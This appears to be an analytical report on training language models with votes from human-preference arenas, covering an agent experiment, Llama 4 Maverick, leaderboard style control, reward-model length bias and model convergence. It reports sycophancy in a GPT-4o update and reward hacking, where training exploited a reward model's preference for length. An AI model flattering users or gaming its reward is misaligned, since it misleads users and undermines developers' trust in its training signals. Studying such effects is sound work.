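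Imitating the winning answers seems to have worked better than training on pairs of winners and losers. The four agents that imitated winners gained 85 points on average, compared with 7 for the four that used pairs, but the imitators started about 60 points lower and so had more room to improve. A difference is plausible because a few hundred votes are a weak signal of what people prefer, while a winning answer is an example a model can copy. GLM-5.3 tried training on pairs and dropped it. Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro each ran eleven rounds of preference training with no new votes between rounds, and only their models fell further behind on the adjusted ratings.

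### Did the votes cause the gains?

The main statistical problem is that gains are measured against NVIDIA Instruct, whose rating in the first arena was very uncertain. Ratings in each arena average 1,000, so when NVIDIA Instruct's rating falls, the average gap between it and the other ten models must shrink. The ten models gained an average of 44 points relative to NVIDIA Instruct, all because its rating fell from 1,094 to 1,054. But the 95% interval for the first rating ran from 990 to 1,200. If the errors in the two arenas are treated as independent, the interval for the average gain runs from roughly -80 to +170 points. The finding that eight of the ten models improved is uncertain for the same reason, because an error in NVIDIA Instruct's rating shifts all ten gaps together.

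Comparisons among the ten agents are more reliable. The DeepSeek-trained model's rating rose from 887 to 1,019, or about three standard errors. No other agent's model had a rating change of even two standard errors. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that one very weak model improved a lot, but only suggestive evidence about the rest.

The ratings are this uncertain because they are based on few votes. They exclude battles with web search, which leaves 795 votes in the first arena and 1,096 in the second, or roughly 145 and 200 for each model. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it reports a private variant's score. The models that gained most tended to be the ones that started lowest. Some of that gain reflects early bad luck that did not recur, but judging by the published intervals, chance explains only about a fifth of the initial spread in ratings.

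The voters and their questions also differed between the rounds. The estimated effect of answer length on votes more than doubled, and the effect of bold text disappeared. The intervals for length overlap, so voters' tastes may not have changed. If the second group did prefer longer answers more strongly, those answers would have gained votes for a reason unrelated to training, although the adjustment should remove much of that effect.

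A more basic problem is that no group of agents got the three extra days without the votes. MiniMax M3.1 Flash came close to this by accident, because it reported ignoring its battles and training its model on that model's own answers to public prompts. The model still gained 68 points, the third-largest improvement. MiniMax M3.1 Flash and Step 5 Preview had joined the first stage about two days late, and their models made two of the three largest gains, so the extra training time may have mattered a great deal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

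The battles also contained other models' answers, so the winning answers an agent trained on were often its rivals', possibly including NVIDIA Instruct's. The agent might have learned from that text even without the votes. A cleaner design would give some agents the battles with the votes, others the same battles with the votes hidden, and the rest only the extra time.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that did have a proper control group. It used a reward model that predicts whether a user will react to a message with "Love". The developers trained one version of their chatbot with a moderate weight on this reward and another with a heavy weight, then randomly assigned users to one of these or to the unchanged chatbot. Users gave the moderate version 9.7% more Love reactions than the unchanged chatbot, and gave the heavily weighted version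 28% more.

Because assignment was random, differences in users or questions are unlikely to explain these gains. Giving the reward more weight also brought more reactions, so training on feedback can evidently cause people to give more of it. The biggest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The heavily trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to react warmly to a friendly goodbye.

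In October 2026, Arena announced that it had trained image generators on 5 million of its votes, and that one of them, FLUX.2-dev, had reached second place on its live image leaderboard. The training also used rewards for meeting explicit criteria, so the votes may not fully explain the ranking. Still, the result supports the view that votes are a usable training signal when there are enough of them, whereas each agent in the October experiment had fewer than 300.

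### What the extra votes didn't measure

Training the agents' models to please voters did little for their scores on other tests. Huang and colleagues measure how much of the gap between the base model's score and NVIDIA Instruct's each model had closed across twelve benchmarks. By this measure, six of the ten models improved, and the median change was only 2 percentage points. Scores for chat and following instructions rose slightly, while scores for knowledge and code slipped.

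Changes in benchmark scores had no clear relation to changes in ratings (rank correlation -0.19). With only ten models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about -0.7 and 0.5, so it rules out little beyond a close match between the two kinds of improvement. The correlation between benchmark scores and adjusted ratings fell from 0.72 before the agents saw votes to 0.30 afterwards. Goodhart's law would predict a fall like this, but it could easily occur by chance in such a small sample.

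The worst safety result came from MiniMax, the only agent that did not train its model on the votes. Its model's score on StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5, where higher is worse. Of the nine models trained on the votes, six gave less harmful help than before, one stayed at zero, and two got worse by half a point or less.

The more likely cause is the extra training that MiniMax M3.1 Flash chose. It fine-tuned the model in three rounds, the last on mathematics problems, and measured progress by accuracy in mathematics. The agents' instructions never mentioned safety. The model also became less likely to end answers in the required format. On one science test, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line needed for scoring, up from 80.

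The model's rating went up while all this happened. Most visitors to an arena presumably don't ask for help with crimes, and don't mind if an answer lacks a line meant for a scoring program. Votes can therefore fail to reflect serious damage, even when they didn't cause it. The MiMo-trained model, whose agent did use its votes, also got much worse on a safety test. Its score on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, fell from 84.7 to 56.5, mostly because it more often named a person when the question gave no basis for choosing one.

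### Llama 4 Maverick: second place and 32nd place

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena (now Arena) and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". That score put the experimental version second, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers then noticed that the experimental version wasn't the model Meta had released, and that its label described it as optimised for conversation.

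LMArena soon added the released version to the leaderboard, and by April 12 it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version had ranked second, or fifth with style control. A reader who picked Maverick for its high rank would have downloaded a model that voters ranked much lower. The Decoder also notes that score differences between models were often marginal, so the thirty-place drop overstates the gap between the two versions.

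LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which let outsiders compare it with the released version. For *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to the released version and had an AI judge compare the answers. Their agreement scores imply that the judge found the experimental version wordier in at least 97% of pairs and more enthusiastic in at least 95%. The experimental version also used far more bold and italic text and followed the requested format somewhat less strictly.

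Voters like some of these traits. In a sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, Findeis and colleagues found that wordier and more structured answers tended to win. That preference was mild, but the difference between the two Mavericks was extreme. Training hard on a mild preference can produce a model that shows the preferred trait in nearly every answer.

Both versions belonged to the same model family and came out at about the same time, so general capability is unlikely to explain the gap. The obvious explanation is tuning for conversation. Style control leaves most of the gap, since fifth is still far above 32nd. Either voters liked things that the adjustment didn't cover, or the experimental version really was better to talk to. Its rank also fell when Arena tried adjusting for emotional tone and emojis as well as style.

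But it isn't clear that Maverick completed the feedback loop, because neither LMArena's statement about the episode, which Willison reproduced, nor Meta's announcement says whether Meta trained on votes from the arena. Meta could have used its own preference data. It had also tested 27 private variants, so part of the high rank may have come from choosing a popular one. The episode still shows that a developer can tune a model to win an arena's votes.

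### GPT-4o: an update that users liked too much

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The feedback came from ChatGPT users rather than a leaderboard, but the basic mechanism was the same, because people rated answers and OpenAI turned those ratings into a reward.

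OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had limited flattery.

A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward, but 3 points higher on users' ratings. If users' ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, flattery pays when

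$$3w - (1 - w) > 0,$$

which means when $w$ is above 25%. Three separate changes that each add 10 percentage points to $w$ would be harmless one at a time, and so would any two of them together. All three would make the flattering answer the better-rewarded one. These numbers are invented, but they show why testing each change separately might not reveal the problem.

OpenAI tested the finished model before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests, which give some users the new model and others the old one, the users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to trust the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

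This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a second vote will catch the mistakes of the first, because the A/B tests relied on much the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. If people enjoy flattery for a few minutes, they'll approve of it in both the training data and the test. In its first statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

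It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. The same update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI did not report in either statement that it had retrained the model without the new reward, which would have been the direct test. OpenAI knew more about its training than outsiders did, so its explanation deserves more trust than their guesses, but it reached that explanation within days of the event and called it an early assessment.

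### From one round to many

Two votes can't show where repeated training leads. Suppose that each round carries over a share $k$ of the models' average gap to the reference, $G$, and that training adds a fixed amount $a$:

$$G_{t+1} = a + kG_t$$

In the October experiment, the average gap went from -103 to -59. This result gives one equation with two unknowns, so it is equally consistent with very different future outcomes.

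| Share carried over, $k$ | Gap after the next round | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -59 | stays at -59 |
| 0.5 | -37 | settles at about -15 |
| 1 | -15 | rises by 44 points every round |

A third vote would be enough to calculate both unknowns if the ratings were exact. With the actual margins of error, even a third vote might not separate the first row from the last.

A small change in one round can also grow large over later rounds. In the earlier example of a model that retrains on the answers people chose, formatted text gained only 5 percentage points in the first round, which a study of this size could easily miss, but made up nearly all of the output after ten. The agents' answers showed no such runaway growth in length. Their median lengths ranged from 61 to 523 tokens before the agents saw votes and from 305 to 508 afterwards, and the three models with the longest answers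 all shortened them. However, the questions had changed, and most agents also trained on a lot of public data, which would slow any drift.

The experiment also left out the ways a public ranking could reinforce itself. Every agent received a similar number of battles regardless of its model's rank, and a high rating brought no users or money. The DeepSeek-trained model rose from last of the ten to third on the adjusted ratings, while the Astra-trained model stayed first. In a public arena, a developer in last place might not get the data or funding for a second attempt.

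People's reactions may also change over more rounds. A ChatGPT user who talks to the same model every day can get tired of being flattered, but an arena visitor talks to an unnamed model for only a few minutes. Visitors can therefore keep voting for a habit that would irritate them within a week.

Running the October experiment for four or five rounds would answer much of this. In each round, some agents would train on real votes, some would train on randomly shuffled votes, and the rest would get only the extra training time. If every round's models stayed in the later arenas, voters could compare old and new versions directly, and the results would no longer depend on a single reference model.

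## How much does style decide votes, and what does training do with it?

Style has a modest effect on a single vote, but training can turn it into a large effect on a model's answers. By Arena's 2024 figures, one standard deviation of extra length added about 43 rating points, which raises the longer answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. When NVIDIA trained a model on human preferences that leaned only slightly towards longer answers, the model's answers more than tripled in length.

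### How style control works

The ordinary rating calculation credits a model with everything that wins it votes, including its formatting. Style control adds separate terms for how the two answers look. In simplified form, the version that LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced makes the log-odds that A beats B

$$\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

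where $\theta$ is a model's rating on the logistic scale. The four $z$ terms compare the answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. If $f$ is one of these counts, its $z$ starts as

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

and LMSYS then rescales it so that one unit is one standard deviation. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens give 0.02 if the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 if they have 40 and 20.

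The calculation estimates the ratings and the four $\gamma$ coefficients together. It can separate a model's strength from its style because each model's answers vary in length. If models tend to win more when their answers are unusually long compared with the opponent's, length gets a positive coefficient. The calculation then uses that coefficient to correct for differences in the models' usual answer lengths. Suppose a model leads its rival by 30 points and its answers are usually half a standard deviation longer. At the 2024 coefficient, length accounts for about 22 of those points, so the adjusted lead is about 8.

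The table shows the coefficients LMSYS published, and what one standard deviation of each feature is worth in rating points.

| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Rating points | Coefficient without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

Length affects votes far more than the other style features do. Lists look over three times as important if the calculation leaves length out, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Adjusting for style left OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest in first place but reordered the models below it. Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

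Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. But the style coefficients vary between groups of voters and models. In the October 2026 experiment with ten training agents, the coefficient for list items was 0.294 in the first arena and 0.222 in the second, compared with 0.031 on Arena. Arena also found that style had different effects on its search leaderboard, and it made unadjusted ratings the default there in August 2025.

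### Bold text and varied vocabulary

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It analyses 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The study used only French-language votes that picked a winner, and measured only the text a voter could see when voting. Its main analysis covers 116 models.

They estimated the effects of formatting alone, then added length and several measures of language. The table shows the change in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

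| Feature | Formatting only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | +16.8% |

A 19% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance to 54.3%, and an 11% increase raises it to 52.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Arena's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the plain difference between two answers rather than the relative difference.

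Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words. It has the largest positive estimate in the full model and almost no correlation with total length. Its association with winning held in several checks, including removing common function words and removing capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names. But it may partly reflect subject matter, because an answer full of specific technical terms also scores high.

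In the full statistical model, the estimated preference for bold text falls from +29.1% to +11.0% once the calculation accounts for which model wrote each answer. Models that people prefer also tend to use more bold text, so simply comparing winning and losing answers overstates the preference for it.

When the calculation included only formatting, the estimate for bold text was higher for votes after a single question (+30.1%) than for votes after a longer conversation (+7.4%). People may rely less on layout once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But people chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or standards from the start.

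These small effects add up across thousands of votes. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's live leaderboard controls for length and formatting by default. On July 27, 2026, that adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

### Does the adjustment remove bias or quality?

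Style control can't separate longer answers that win because they are thorough from those that win because they only look thorough. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question on which a model writes out its steps, which makes the answer longer and probably better. If such answers win, style control attributes some of their success to length and subtracts that part from the rating of any model that usually explains its reasoning.

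One result from Compar:IA suggests that length carries some information about quality. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. One would expect this if short answers often leave out something the reader needs. A single coefficient for length therefore fits neither group very well.

Loading time shows the problem more clearly. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, runs an arena inside its own chat application, and its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Slower answers tended to win, and the company suggests that people took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. But extended thinking is what makes that version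 slow, and it did help on difficult prompts, so the adjustment penalised the model partly for something that may have improved its answers.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusted rankings don't seem to agree better than raw ones with benchmarks that involve no voting. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they examined, though every interval for the change included zero. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were not among the models matched with the index, so the comparison couldn't test whether their large shifts were justified.

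This is a fairly serious problem for anyone who reads the adjusted ranking as a ranking by substance, but it isn't decisive, because most benchmarks check for correct answers, and a reader may reasonably prefer the clearer of two correct answers. Style control could be removing a superficial bias that happens to correlate with capability, or it could be removing part of what makes an answer useful. The data fit both explanations.

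An experiment could separate these by showing voters the same content in different, randomly chosen layouts. LMSYS said in 2024 that it was looking forward to running randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment in September 2026. In an early study, *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers, and found that factual errors lowered an answer's rating less than excessive brevity or bad grammar did. So at least some judges reward presentation over accuracy, but the study doesn't show how often Arena's voters do.

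### From a slight preference to a very long answer

A reward model learns people's preference for longer answers, whatever the reason for it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons by paid annotators. The dataset is part of the HelpSteer3 data that NVIDIA later combined with arena votes to train reward models for its Nemotron 3 series. In the three English-language parts, which cover general questions, science and code, preferred answers were between 9% and 19% longer than rejected ones, compared with only 3.6% longer in the multilingual part.

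Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English data and another on the multilingual data. They tested both on RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. When both answers were concise, each reward model picked the correct one about 85% of the time. The English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% when only the wrong answer was long, and to 54.9%, close to chance, when the wrong answer also had elaborate formatting. The multilingual model's accuracy fell only to 78.3% and 76.7% under the same conditions.

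Next they trained copies of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score. They trained a third copy with an earlier NVIDIA reward model. The table shows each model's average answer on Arena Hard and its score from an AI judge.

| Reward model used | Characters | Headings | Bold passages | List items | Arena Hard score |
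|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3,020 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 62.4 |
| English | 10,203 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 2,946 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 69.8 |
| Earlier NVIDIA model | 3,558 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 15.7 | 80.7 |

Preferred answers in the three parts of the English data averaged about 1,800 to 2,300 characters. The model trained with the English reward produced answers averaging 10,203 characters, more than six standard deviations above the mean of any part. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favour length, and that online training let the language model exploit this with answers far longer than those the reward model was trained on.

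The formula behind DPO shows how so small a preference can have so large an effect, because it multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose that the reference model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and that each unit of length adds $a$ to the reward. The new lengths then follow a bell curve with the same spread and a mean of

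$$\mu + \frac{a s^2}{\beta}$$

If $\mu$ is 3,000 characters, $s$ is 1,000, and an extra 1,000 characters add 0.1 to the reward, the preference for length is very mild: an answer 1,000 characters longer would win only 52.5% of the time. Yet the average answer grows to 4,000 characters when $\beta$ is 0.1 and to 13,000 when $\beta$ is 0.01. These numbers are invented, and a real reward model's scores wouldn't keep rising with length at the same rate. But a reward model trained on few 13,000-character answers is poorly equipped to detect when an answer is too long.

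How strongly the data favors a style doesn't reliably predict whether training will amplify it. In the multilingual data, preferred answers had 76.5% more bold passages than rejected ones, a larger gap than in any of the English parts, but the model trained with the multilingual reward used slightly less bold text on Arena Hard than before. Presumably, a reward model can learn that bold text accompanies good answers in its data without learning to reward bold text itself.

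Wang and colleagues defend some of the extra length. In their example, a user asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The starting model gave a tune and a short explanation. The model trained with the English reward added an introduction to the notation, an annotated example, software suggestions and tips on composing. They argue that a beginner may want all this and other readers can skip it.

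That seems fair for some readers, but part of the extra material here is wrong. The long answer says that sharps and flats are written # and b, but ABC notation uses ^ and _. It also says that an apostrophe raises a note by a semitone, when it raises it by an octave. A beginner is the reader least likely to notice these errors, and would probably find the long answer more helpful when voting.

Much of the gain in the Arena Hard score didn't require such long answers, since training with the earlier NVIDIA reward model produced about three quarters of it with answers only 18% longer than the starting model's. AI judges also tend to favour long answers, and *Style Outweighs Substance* found that their preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. The score of 87.0 is therefore good evidence that the training produced answers an AI judge prefers, but weaker evidence that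 it helped users.

### Can training improve answers without making them longer?

The English and multilingual reward models differ in much more than length bias, and Wang and colleagues used different prompts with each. A better test would train the same language model against reward models that differ mainly in length bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) comes close. It compares several methods of removing length bias and uses each corrected reward model to train the same Llama 8B models. The paper's own method reduced the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench to 0.468, the lowest of those tested. Training with the corrected reward didn't harm the language models' reasoning or knowledge, and may have improved both.

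So a weaker preference for length doesn't seem to do much harm to the abilities that benchmarks can check. The experiment gives less evidence about whether people would like the shorter answers. The correlation of 0.468 is still substantial, though some of it may be legitimate, since longer answers are sometimes better.

Richer human feedback may help more than a correction for length. A written comment can explain that an answer won because it was complete, information that a vote alone doesn't provide. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares a reward model that learned from people's written comments with one that learned only which answer they chose. The paper uses each to train the same 7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3 prompts. The model trained with the comment-based reward wrote shorter answers, and its win rate on Arena-Hard v2 was 12.9 percentage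 points higher on average across four AI judges.

AI judges can fail to mark down wordy answers. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small Qwen model with different rewards, including a general reward model trained on preference pairs and a much smaller scorer that compared each answer with a reference answer. GPT-4 gave these two copies almost identical average marks, 3.99 and 3.98 out of 5. Human evaluators found that the copy trained with the general reward model wrote long, overly wordy answers, which Li and colleagues think probably inflated its mark.

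Corrections can also fail on kinds of data they were not fitted to. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests a method of removing the influence of length from a reward model's internal calculations. For one reward model, the correction raised the correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44 on such data. A developer who checked only familiar data would have thought the correction had worked.

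### What a fixed list leaves out

Style control changes how an arena turns votes into ratings but leaves the votes themselves unchanged, so a reward model trained on them still learns whatever style the voters preferred unless the developer corrects for it separately. Style control therefore affects the loop mainly through incentives, because a developer who wants a high published rating gains less by making answers longer.

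That incentive applies only to the features on the list. Suppose that heavier formatting and a warmer tone would each raise a model's raw rating by 20 points. If the adjustment for formatting works perfectly, only the warmer tone raises the published rating. A developer who tests many variants and releases the one with the highest adjusted rating will tend to pick a warm one, even without planning to.

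Correcting one bias in a reward model can also redirect training pressure towards others, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) calls bias substitution. Besides length and bold text, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks and exclamation marks among the other possible biases in a reward model's scores. CHARM avoids a fixed list of biases by correcting the total score, but it went from favouring emojis to penalising them.

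In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emojis to the style adjustment, using a Google model to classify the tone of answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones about 64% of the time, before accounting for which models wrote them. After accounting for that, tone had much smaller coefficients than length, and the emoji coefficient was slightly below zero. The extra controls still lowered the ranks of xAI's Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral tone.

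Maverick still ranked fifth with ordinary style control, and it is the clearest example of a model that gained from features style control doesn't adjust for. But it isn't evidence that style control pushed developers towards tone, because Meta tuned the model when most readers still saw the raw ranking. Arena made style control the default only the following month.

In more recent data from Compar:IA, vocabulary variety was more strongly associated with votes than bold text or length, but neither Arena's four features nor Compar:IA's standard adjustment includes it. A developer could probably train a model to use more varied words, but it is unknown whether that would win votes, because the association may come from the content that those words express.

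Training can change stylistic features such as how often a model uses em dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes in models' prose and found 10.6 per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Meta's Llama models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used about one every 2,000 words, and the post-trained version used none. The paper attributes the high rates in other models to preference training, which is plausible, but developers' data and instructions also differ. The paper doesn't show that arena voters like em dashes.

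This evidence shows that voters reward features outside the list and that training can change those features. It doesn't show that the adjustment led developers to move from one kind of style to another. A researcher could test this by measuring listed and unlisted features in new models, using battles from before and after May 2025. If length and formatting levelled off while warmth and other unlisted features kept rising, substitution would be a likely explanation. Arena would need to release enough recent battles for this test.

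Style control also misses any change that all models make together. Its features measure relative differences between two answers, so if every model doubled the length of every answer, those features would stay the same and the adjusted ratings would not reflect the change.

Controlling for more style features would close some of these gaps, but each added feature risks removing more of the real differences in quality, because tone, vocabulary and sentence structure are part of how an answer explains something. In the Compar:IA data, adding length and language to the formatting controls lowered the ranking's correlation with the Capabilities Index from 0.703 to 0.635. With only 38 models, that drop could be chance, but it is not evidence that more controls produce a better ranking.

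## Do models that compete on one leaderboard become alike?

The ratings of models near the top of Arena's leaderboard have moved much closer together since 2024, but developers have kept some distinct strengths. On creative tasks, models from different developers give responses that are more alike than those of different people. Competition for votes may contribute to both, but nobody has yet separated its effect from the effects of shared training data, copying and preference training in general.

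### Three kinds of likeness

Two models are alike in level if voters like them about equally overall. They are alike in profile if they are strong and weak at the same tasks, relative to their own averages. They are alike in expression if they use similar wording or offer similar ideas.

Models can be alike in overall rating, in relative strengths across tasks, or in style, and still differ in the other two. A model that excels at code can have the same overall rating as one that excels at fiction. The small and large versions of a model may have the same relative strengths and still be 200 points apart. Two models could even tie on every kind of task while one is terse and the other chatty. So closer ratings don't necessarily mean people have less choice, and models that use the same metaphor aren't necessarily equally good at mathematics.

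### Investing to win votes

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat a leaderboard as a game. Each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding and writing. A production function turns the investment into capabilities, and some developers' production functions are better than others' at particular things. Developer $i$ then tries to maximise

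$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k w_k\, \sigma(\theta_{i,k} - \theta_{j,k}) - c\Big(\sum_k x_{i,k}\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of developers, $\theta_{i,k}$ is how good developer $i$'s model is at capability $k$, $x_{i,k}$ is the developer's investment in that capability, and $c$ is the cost of that investment. The function $\sigma$ gives the chance of winning a vote, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and $w_k$ is the weight of each capability in the overall win rate. The game is in equilibrium when no developer could do better by changing only its own investment.

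If all developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they invest identically and build identical models. The weights are the same for everyone, so an extra hour of coding work is worth the same to each developer. Raman and colleagues also prove that nearly identical production functions lead to nearly identical profiles, provided the equilibrium is stable enough that small differences don't grow.

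Developers with different production functions can end up with different profiles. In the paper's first example, two developers compete on two equally weighted capabilities, such as coding and writing. Investing $x$ in a capability yields $\log(1+x)$ for the developer that is good at it and a quarter as much for the other. Each unit of investment costs 1/18, on a scale where winning every vote is worth 1. In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its strong capability and nothing in its weak one.

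To see why, take the developer that is good at coding. Its lead of $\log 2$ wins it two thirds of the coding votes, and it wins one third of the writing votes. More investment in coding would raise its overall win rate at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{9} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{18}$$

per unit. The factors are the weight on coding, the rate at which wins rise with capability at these odds, and the rate at which capability rises with investment. The gain exactly equals the cost, so the developer stops there. The same calculation for writing gives 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/4, or 1/36, which is half the cost, so it never starts.

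If both developers are instead equally good at both capabilities, each invests 1.25 units in coding and 1.25 in writing, and their models are identical. Each developer invests two and a half times as much as the specialists did but still wins half the votes.

Different production functions don't guarantee different models, though. In a second example, each kind of investment improves both capabilities to some extent, and one capability counts for 65% of the win rate. One developer puts all its money into the first kind of investment, and its rival puts everything into the second. Their capabilities come out at (0.022, 0.326) and (0.021, 0.292), which are nearly the same proportions. They build the same kind of model because both are pursuing the capability that counts most.

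### What 422 models show

Raman and colleagues then examined Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used eight prompt categories that had ratings throughout, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

The models' scores have clearly converged. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4, so the convergence doesn't come only from a few companies releasing many models each.

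Some of the narrowing may come from the list getting longer. If ratings follow a bell curve, increasing the number of models from 100 to 300 shrinks the expected gap between first and 50th place by about a quarter, even if the spread of quality stays the same. The gap shrank by 66%, so the longer list probably explains only part of the change.

Developers also tended to improve most where they were furthest behind. Raman and colleagues studied 106 cases in which one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. Each additional 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category predicted 4.8 points more improvement there, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 7.1. The estimate controls for each developer's usual standing in a category and for that category's general progress each quarter.

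Noise in the ratings produces some apparent catch-up, because an unluckily low rating for the old model makes both the lag and the later improvement look bigger. When 116,257 battles were randomly split in half and each half was used to rate the same models, noise alone produced about 1 point of apparent catch-up for every 10 points of lag, far less than the 4.8 observed.

It is less clear that developers were responding to their rivals. When Raman and colleagues separated the lag into its two parts, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model (the estimate was -0.078, with a standard error of 0.116). Developers seem to have improved more where their own previous model was weak. A developer that studies the leaderboard and fixes its model's weak spots would produce this pattern, but so might one that ignores the leaderboard. Models vary from release to release, and an unusually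 poor result in mathematics tends to be followed by a more normal one. Splitting the votes can't rule this out, because in this case the old model really was worse.

### Have developers kept their strengths?

To compare profiles, Raman and colleagues took the category scores of each developer's top-rated model and subtracted the developer's overall strength and the average for each category. The remainders show where a developer does better or worse than expected. They found no sign of a profile common to all developers. The average similarity between two developers' remainders was -0.048, compared with -0.051 when they shuffled the data.

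That comparison can't reveal much, however, because subtracting the category averages removes whatever all the developers share. If every developer gained 50 points at coding, the coding average would rise by 50 and no developer's remainder would change. The shuffled data have the same property, so the two figures were almost certain to be close.

The persistence of particular strengths is better evidence. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer's models did better than expected in every quarter or worse than expected in every quarter. If the direction were random each quarter, practically none would have done so over about eleven quarters. Anthropic's models, for example, did worse than expected on English prompts, and Cohere's did better than expected at creative writing. Some developers also resemble each other. Google's and Meta's models are relatively strong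 at creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak at coding and mathematics, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's are relatively good at following instructions and handling long prompts.

These strengths and weaknesses grew at first but have shrunk lately, so models have become less specialised. Part of this decline may simply reflect that ratings have bunched together, which tends to shrink every kind of difference.

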